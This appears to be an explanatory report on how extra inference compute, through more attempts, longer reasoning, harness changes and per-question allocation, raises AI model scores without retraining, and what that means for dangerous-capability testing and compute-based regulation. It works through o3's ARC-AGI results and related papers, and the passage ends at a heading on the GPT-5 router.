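# Dynamic allocation of compute in AI systems: capability gains without retraining, and what they mean for testing and regulation

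## Compute at run time and the meaning of a sudden gain

Dynamic allocation of compute means varying how much computation an AI model uses when it runs, or which parts of it run, without changing the trained model. The same language model may fail a mathematics problem in one short try but solve it in a longer one, or on the fortieth try out of a hundred. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computation it uses when it runs. This matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, often at one fixed setting, and to legislators who have based rules on how much computation was used to build a model.

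A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the model after training. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its output one token at a time. For each new token, numbers representing the text so far pass through the model's layers from first to last, which is called a forward pass. The pass produces a prediction of the next token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

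Training compute and inference compute are both measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total used to produce the weights. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the total used to run the finished model on a task.

### What a token costs

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, which uses each weight once per token. The hardware multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses it for current models. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, or 6N FLOP. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that training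 adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it works out how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs to each layer.

N here means the weights that are active for a given token. In a dense model that is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, the experts, and a small component called the expert router sends each token through only a few, so the model does far less arithmetic than its size suggests. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). One token therefore costs about 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP, an eighteenth of what it would cost if every weight took part. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, puts the text for pre-training (the first and longest stage of training)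 at 14.8 trillion tokens. The rest is multiplication:

| Job | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| A short answer | 1,000 | 7.4 × 10^13 |
| A long chain of reasoning | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| A hundred such chains | 2 million | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Pre-training, at 6 FLOP per active weight | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The hundred chains of reasoning used 2,000 times as much compute as the short answer, and pre-training used about 22 million times as much as the hundred chains. So a single user can apply thousands of times more compute to one problem and still use far less than a training run. The total compute becomes large when millions of people do this at once.

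The 2N rule leaves out attention, the step that compares each new token with the tokens before it. This step takes more compute as the text gets longer. The 2020 paper could ignore it because its models handled short texts. For an agent working through a text of 100,000 tokens or more, 2N alone is an underestimate. Epoch AI counts attention separately.

### Where extra compute can go

A rough formula for the whole cost of a task is

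inference compute ≈ 2 × active weights per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

and there are four places where someone can add compute or direct it better.

Compute at run time depends partly on the depth of each forward pass. A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, and each repetition uses their weights again, which adds compute without making the stored model bigger. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) examines two such models, Ouro and Huginn.

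The choice of experts can also change at run time. The router in a mixture-of-experts model could send each token to more experts, which uses more compute, or to different ones, which uses about the same amount. Re-routing to different experts is unusual among the changes listed here because it could raise the score without raising the FLOP count.

A model can also reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps as tokens before it answers. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that lengthens or shortens this reasoning.

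Finally, a user can pay for more attempts or for a longer run by an agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. For example, it may write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Making separate attempts is called parallel scaling, while extending a single attempt, with or without tools, is called serial scaling.

These routes give different results even with the same token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, using the same token budgets in three ways. With 1,000 tokens, several separate attempts scored 80.0%, longer reasoning 60.0%, and a loop that fed results back to the model 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop scored 93.3%, separate attempts 77.8%, and longer reasoning 73.3%. The loop's lead over separate attempts amounts to only two or three tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The change of order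 is more interesting, because a tester who tried only one method, or only the smaller budget, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method would gain most from more tokens.

Token counts can also rise because the jobs are longer, just as longer jobs take people more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes keeping the term "inference scaling" for cases where the model's cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. On that view, an agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as long has only done a bigger job. The distinction matters less to safety testers, because in either case a test whose budget is too small for the job will miss the ability.

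### A hundred tries at two per cent

Parallel scaling has simple mathematics. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts, about 51% in 35, 87% in 100 and 98% in 200, all with the same model. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived the formula and checked its shape against data from small open models on 128 mathematics problems, where it held problem by problem.

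A benchmark score alone is not enough to predict the gain from extra attempts. A score of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance on every problem, in which case a hundred tries would raise the score to 87%. It could also mean that the model always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the others. A hundred tries would then add nothing, because extra attempts help only on problems the model has some chance of solving. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results of both kinds. A small model called Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. On competitive programming problems, every model in the Pythia family scored zero, even with 10,000 attempts.

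The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to identify the right answer. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question has p = 25%, so sixteen guesses include the right option 99% of the time, but the guesser still doesn't know which option it is. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, from precision, the ability to pick that answer out. When they increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts on mathematics word problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose one answer per problem, either the most common one or the one that a second model scored highest. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

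That gap closes when a machine can check the answer. On a set of real software faults, Brown and colleagues raised the share that a model repaired from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, because automatic tests could confirm a working repair. A stolen password can likewise be checked by trying to log in, but there is no such check for an essay on foreign policy. This is a reason to expect the largest gains in programming, formal mathematics and hacking, and hacking is among the abilities that safety testers worry about most.

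### Three senses of "sudden"

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it is allowed to use. People may mean any of three things when they call a gain on this curve sudden, and a gain can easily be sudden in one sense and gradual in another.

A "sudden gain" may mean that the score stays near zero up to some compute budget, then jumps within a narrow range above it. Supporting this claim takes measurements at several budgets, because two points far apart fit a sharp jump and a gradual rise equally well.

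People who call a gain sudden may mean that it is available at once. Training a new model takes weeks or months, whereas raising a token limit requires only changing a setting and paying for the extra compute. OpenAI did this when it ran its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles at a second, far larger budget. Even if performance rises smoothly between the old budget and the new one, a developer can go straight to the larger budget without running the model at any in between.

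Or they may mean that the gain surprised people who had relied on an earlier test. In this sense, the gain was sudden relative to what those people knew. If the test had also covered the larger compute budget, its results would have included the gain, and the people relying on them would not have been surprised.

Averaging does a good deal to keep these senses tangled. Take five imaginary tasks, each of which the model solves once its budget reaches a certain size and never below it:

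| Token budget | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Task E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The model goes from always failing each task to always solving it at a particular budget. The average rises 20 points each time the budget roughly triples, and with 500 tasks instead of five it would look like a straight line on the usual logarithmic axis. If task E is the dangerous one, the smooth average doesn't show at what budget the model will start to solve it. A tester who stopped at 100,000 tokens would report 40% for a model that scores 100% with 3 million.

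Published curves are made in much the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts each run's score as zero until the token count at which it first reaches its final value, and as that value from then on. The benchmark curve is the mean of those steps. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) plots single questions next to the average for a small open model on a mathematics benchmark, with the number of sampled answers as the budget. The single-question curves were scattered from 0 to 1, while the average rose smoothly.

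The average rises smoothly only if the tasks need different amounts of compute. If all five tasks in the table needed about 300,000 tokens, the average would jump as well. On real benchmarks the spread seems to come from differences in task length. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the compute an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled human, so each larger budget lets the agent complete some longer tasks. Repeated attempts behave similarly. For one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. But if the chances of success across a benchmark were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 1/(k + 1), which falls far more slowly because the hard problems keep failing. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result that the number of problems with a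 success chance near zero determines how slowly the average improves.

Even on a single task, performance need not jump suddenly if it is plotted as a probability. Each run either succeeds or fails, but the success rate over many runs can rise gradually, as it did above from 2% to 18%, 51% and 87%. After one of its models disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models solved that problem at different amounts of test-time compute.

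Researchers have already had a similar argument about training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that some abilities seemed to be missing from small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones, until critics argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had created the jumps, since the same models improved steadily on finer measures. That objection is a strong one, but it probably does not explain every case. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds sharp rises even on a continuous measure, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The paper also discusses an earlier hypothesis that models learn many separate skills abruptly and that the total looks smooth. The table above would show the same pattern if its columns were amounts of training compute.

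### Frozen weights and earlier preparation

A gain "without retraining" strictly means that a model with the same weights produced both the lower score and the higher one. A comparison between last year's model on a small compute budget and this year's model on a large one does not qualify, because both the model and the budget changed.

A gain that requires no retraining can still depend heavily on earlier training. The standard example is o1, which OpenAI announced as a reasoning model in 2024. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces two charts from the announcement, which show the model's mathematics score rising with additional reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with additional inference compute. The gains in the second chart require no retraining. But reinforcement learning is also how such a model learns to reason productively at length,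 and according to the essay, a model of GPT-4's generation probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Its curve would reach a plateau, where more compute adds little or nothing. Looped models raise the same issue, since their developers build and train them to repeat layers. Brown and colleagues' repeated sampling, by contrast, worked on plain models that nobody had prepared for it. Both kinds of gain come without retraining, but far fewer gains are available to any model regardless of how it was trained.

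Two common oversight tools each rely on a single number. A fixed-budget test runs a model up to one limit, often a token budget for each attempt, and reports the score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers this adequate when the score levels off early, but misleading when the score is still rising at high budgets, because the result is then only a lower bound. A training-compute threshold is an amount of compute, set in a law or agreement, above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* cites the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about a third of that amount, and running the finished model for longer does not add to its training compute.

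## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI: one model, two budgets

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented a new reasoning model called o3, along with its scores on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet created the puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might fill in every enclosed shape or reflect a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are fairly easy for people, but language models did badly on them for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, scored 5%.

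ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings that OpenAI specified. These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
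| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. This makes it a case of parallel scaling. Running time rose only about tenfold while compute rose 172-fold, which is consistent with many attempts running side by side.

The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts because they depend on the price list used. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles, put the cost of the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize later recalculated the costs at $80 per million tokens. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

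### Twelve points for 172 times the compute

The larger setting used 172 times as much compute and added 11.8 percentage points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase (11.8 / log₁₀ 172). ARC Prize also ran both settings on 400 public puzzles, where the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% with 86 times as many tokens, a gain of about 4.5 points per tenfold increase.

On the unpublished puzzles, the extra attempts cut o3's failure rate by nearly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But o3 still failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts at each, and ARC Prize considered those puzzles straightforward for humans.

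The gain was available immediately, but there are no published scores between 6 and 1,024 attempts, so it is unclear whether the score rose steadily or had already levelled off by 100 attempts. The answer depends partly on how OpenAI chose a final answer from the attempts, and OpenAI has not published its method. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes the usual approach, a vote among the attempts.

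Suppose o3 did choose its answers by voting among its attempts. If the right grid turns up in 30% of attempts and the wrong grids are all different, the right grid wins once two attempts produce it. With six attempts that happens 58% of the time, and with 1,024 it is practically certain. But if one wrong grid turns up in 40% of attempts, more attempts make that grid more likely to win. Voting therefore tends to gain a lot from the first few dozen attempts and little after that. Brown and colleagues' small Llama model gained less than one point from choosing among 10,000 attempts instead of 100. If o3 followed that pattern, much of its gain could have come well before the thousandth attempt.

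### The larger jump came with new training

o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI with its smaller compute budget and 88% with its larger one, so the larger budget alone added about 12 points. The often-quoted rise from 5% to 88% starts from GPT-4o's score and includes the gap of about 71 points between GPT-4o and o3 at the smaller budget. That gap does not count as a gain without retraining, because the two models have different weights.

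Extra inference compute also contributed to the first jump, because even at its smaller setting o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. But ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved these results with any amount of extra compute. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The training may have raised both scores, but it is not a good explanation for the difference between them, because both runs used the same weights.

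OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, after GPT-4o and before o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes them as specially trained to emulate reasoning and given extra time to generate and refine that reasoning before answering.

### How a model learns to reason at length

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Developers can teach a model to write useful ones by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem. A program then checks each final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely, and then the process repeats with new problems. Formally,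 the algorithm looks for the weights θ that maximise the average reward over all problems and attempts:

J(θ) = E[r]

One common algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it (the algorithm also rescales these numbers). If all eight fail, every attempt is average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

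If attempts in which the model double-checks a step or tries a second approach succeed more often, training will make those habits more common, and the chains of thought will tend to grow even if the reward doesn't depend on length. This is how a model learns to use a large token budget well. OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained o3.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pre-training compute would produce the same gains as this kind of training. The researchers fitted a curve showing how ordinary models' benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. To match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions, an ordinary model would need about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Across several benchmarks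 and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%.

That tenfold figure covers both the training and the longer thinking it makes possible. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps to separate the two, because the same model runs with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI found that each contributed about half. Since the contributions multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each, and only the gain from longer thinking is available without retraining. The model used 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

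These numbers are rough because Epoch AI had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. The gains were large on competition mathematics but very small on creative writing and on guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

### New ability or better reliability

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model can now solve problems it never could before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. The second possibility is plausible because, in this training, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

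Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They used open models, mainly from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, by nearly 30 points in one comparison. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

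A made-up example with two problems shows how the lead can change hands. The two middle columns give the chance of success on one attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model five times better on a first attempt, and it has also lost problem B altogether.

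A base model that makes hundreds of attempts might guess the right number by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a solution that passes every test is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did give models new ways of reasoning.

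Later work has got past the limit with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher on both a single attempt and 256 attempts. This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. It does not overturn the earlier finding, because the new reasoning came from the teacher's guidance, much as it does in distillation.

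The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a task has 200 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it less than once in a billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 13% of the time. Training that only made single steps more reliable would look like a new ability on the whole task, and no realistic number of attempts with the base model would have revealed it. The problems Yue and colleagues used were much shorter, and their models were small. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison for o3, because OpenAI has not released its base model.

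### The o3 that the public got

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the preview that ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the original puzzles, and under 3% at both settings on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles, had tuned it for chat, and was not offering the preview's level of compute. Because several things changed at once, the drop from the preview's 76% cannot be put down to the smaller budget.

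At high effort, the model initially returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before the connection failed or timed out, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the easier puzzles came back first. By June it had a usable high-effort score of 60.8%, at $0.50 per puzzle.

Going from low to medium effort therefore added 12 points, about as many as the December preview had gained from 172 times the compute. Medium effort cost only about twice as much as low, at least on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize published both costs. Longer thinking may have been a much cheaper way to gain points than more attempts, although a model at 41% has more easy puzzles left to solve than one at 76%. The related o3-pro cost eight times as much per puzzle but did no better, scoring 59.3% at high effort.

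### Effort settings in 2026

Newer models have reached the flat part of the curve on the original puzzles. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs per puzzle for Claude Opus 4.8:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% ($0.67) | 62.2% ($1.68) |
| Medium | 91.5% ($0.91) | 71.7% ($2.39) |
| High | 92.0% ($1.04) | 72.1% ($2.74) |
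| Max | 92.5% ($2.33) | run not completed |

At low effort, Opus 4.8 slightly beat the o3 preview's best score at about one seven-thousandth of the cost. Higher effort added little on the original puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort added more than nine points, but going from medium to high added less than half a point. A difference that small is not meaningful, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. Opus 4.8's successor showed a similar pattern at higher effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% on the original puzzles at both high and max effort, and on ARC-AGI-2 it reports 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max.

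ARC-AGI-3, the current version, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. It also depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six effort settings with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward its own notes. The other uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories.

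| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the standard harness, the score rose by 45 points between low and max effort, yet the whole run cost less, probably because the model thought more before each move and so needed far fewer moves. An effort setting is therefore a poor measure of total compute when the model works as an agent. With OpenAI's tools, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

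OpenAI had found the cause in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once a game's history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The weights were the same, so this was strictly a gain without retraining, and it used less compute. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A tester who had tried all six of GPT-6 Astra's effort settings with the standard harness would have put Astra's limit at about 63%.

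## Deciding how long to think on each question

An effort setting like GPT-6 Astra's applies to every question in a test, easy or hard. A system can also decide for each question how much compute to use and what to do with it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics.

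Their method depends on how hard each question is for the model answering it. To estimate this, they had the model answer every question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of right answers. A deployed system has no answer key, so they also tried replacing that share with the average score from a verifier, a second model trained to judge solutions. The two versions mostly gave similar results.

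### Search or revision

Snell and colleagues used best-of-N sampling as their baseline, in which a model writes N separate answers and a verifier picks one. They compared it with two other ways to use the same amount of compute.

In beam search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps, the verifier keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard questions (the third and fourth groups). On the two easiest groups, its results got worse as the budget grew, probably because a more thorough search also finds more bad solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Some of these were only a step or two long, and others ended with repetition that added nothing.

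In revision, the model sees its earlier attempts and tries to write a better one. Spending the whole budget on a single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt is usually close. On harder questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so the researchers chose an answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last one.

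Picking the best method for each difficulty group saved up to three quarters of the compute. With revisions, 64 answers could outperform 256 from best-of-N, and with search, 16 answers came close to matching 64 from best-of-N. But these figures leave out the 2,048 answers per question used to estimate difficulty, eight times the largest number allowed in the search experiments. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

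The allocation itself required no retraining, but it relied on PaLM 2 models that Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned to revise answers and verify steps. They fine-tuned the models because prompting an ordinary model to correct itself did not work well.

They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that gave a single answer to each question. To equalise the total compute, they let the smaller model spend on inference whatever it had saved by being cheaper to train and run. If the larger model has M times as many weights, the smaller one can use

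M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute. R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it read in pre-training. With M = 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal compute when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22, because a heavily used model has to spread the savings over many more answers.

The smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions when R was low, while the larger model generally won on the hardest questions and, as R rose, on easier ones too. The larger model was not given extra attempts, so the comparison does not show which would do better if both had them. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question.

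### Moving a fixed budget to the hard questions

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model solves on 90% of attempts, and 50 hard ones, which it solves on 5%. A program can check the answers, and there is enough compute for 800 attempts. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives these expected results:

| | Attempts per easy question | Attempts per hard question | Easy solved | Hard solved | Total |
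|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 8 | 8 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 66.8 |
| Moved to hard questions | 2 | 14 | 49.5 | 25.6 | 75.1 |

Moving 300 attempts from the easy questions to the hard ones raises the score by about eight points. An even split would need about 1,400 attempts to reach the same score, so the change could also be described as saving over 40% of the compute. It doesn't raise the highest score the model can reach, because either allocation would solve the whole test with enough attempts at every question.

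The gain shrinks if the model can't solve some of the hard questions at all. Say it solves 25 of them on 10% of attempts and never solves the other 25. The average success rate is still 5%, but the same reallocation now raises the total only from about 64 to 69. A system that could recognise the impossible questions and give them one attempt each would reach 73. Extra compute therefore helps most on hard questions that the model can sometimes solve.

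A system with an automatic checker can stop working on each question as soon as an answer passes, so it doesn't need to predict which questions are easy. The 50 easy questions would then take only about 56 attempts in total. Without a checker, the system needs another way to decide which questions should get more compute, and that method has to use much less compute than generating 2,048 answers.

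### Four methods from 2026

One option is to predict from the wording of the question. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a price λ for each sampled answer. For each question x, the ideal number of samples b is the one that maximises

accuracy(x, b) − λb

where accuracy is the chance that a majority vote among the samples is right. At a price of 2 points per sample, going from one sample to eight costs 14 points. That is worth paying if the chance rises from 50% to 80%, but not if it rises from 95% to 99%. Lowering the price makes the system use more samples, so the researchers adjusted it until the average matched their budget.

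The researchers worked out the ideal number of samples for each question from 48 recorded answers to it. They then trained a small classifier to predict that number from 16 simple features, such as the question's length and whether it contained fractions, along with an uncertainty estimate from one call to the model. The ideal allocation gave one sample to easy questions and to hopeless ones, and many to those in between.

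With a limit of three samples per question on average, the adaptive method raised DeepSeek-V3's score on 200 MATH questions from 51.7% to 57.5%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B gained five to six points. The comparison slightly favoured the adaptive method because the fixed method could use only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. It therefore used two, while the adaptive method averaged 2.73, and a vote between two answers is no better than a single answer. Allocating samples at random, with an average of 2.98, scored 53.4%, about four points below the adaptive method. Only the classifier needed training, not the language models. The gains were limited to small budgets, as every method levelled off above about three samples per question.

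A system can also adjust its approach while it works. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to plan its approach to each question, choose tools such as a numerical check, and pick a search method. A verifier scored each step, and after ten rounds the system returned the solution with the best average score. All weights stayed frozen. On MATH-500, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.8% with a single direct attempt to 65.4%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 71.2% to 81.4%.

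For Qwen, however, adaptive choice does not seem to explain the gain. Bilal and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed settings, and seven of them matched the adaptive system's 81.4%. One of the seven was five rounds of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the verifier picking the best. The adaptive system also used slightly more FLOP than the fixed setting the paper compares it with. Its advantage was that nobody had to find a good setting first. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the adaptive system scored 13.3% against 10.0% for the best fixed setting, a difference of one problem.

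The third method reuses what the model has already solved, without changing its weights. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), the system tries every question once, sets aside the ones it solves, and retries the rest. Each new prompt includes up to three similar questions with the model's own solutions. On MinervaMath, a set of 272 reasoning questions, this raised the coverage of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 41.5% after the first round to 66.2% after the fourth. Retrying without examples reached 52.9%. On a set of difficult science questions, the method also used 24% fewer tokens.

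The main experiments used the answer key to decide which questions were solved, which a deployed system could not do. The method still beat its baselines when it used agreement among the model's answers, or another model's judgement, instead of the key. It helped much less when the questions had little in common. On a deliberately mixed set of 60 questions, it solved one more than retrying without examples did. The method also complicates testing, because a model's result on one question depends on which other questions are in the batch.

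Lastly, developers can train the model itself to choose. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to begin each response with a token that selects no, short or long reasoning. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, with a different reward for each mode. The reward for a correct answer was up to 1.3 with no reasoning and up to 1.2 with short reasoning, but both shrank as the response got longer. With long reasoning, it stayed at 1.0. As a result, short reasoning had the highest reward for responses between about 800 and 3,000 tokens, and long reasoning had the highest reward beyond that.

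After training, the model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500, an average of 2,811 instead of 4,796, but its score fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The savings were larger on easy school word problems (76%) and smaller on AIME problems (12%), where nearly every question needs long reasoning. This method changed the weights and saved tokens without raising the best score. An earlier version with two modes failed on a number puzzle. Longer reasoning solved almost no extra puzzles, so choosing between modes brought no benefit, and the model ended up using one mode for everything.

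### The GPT-5 router

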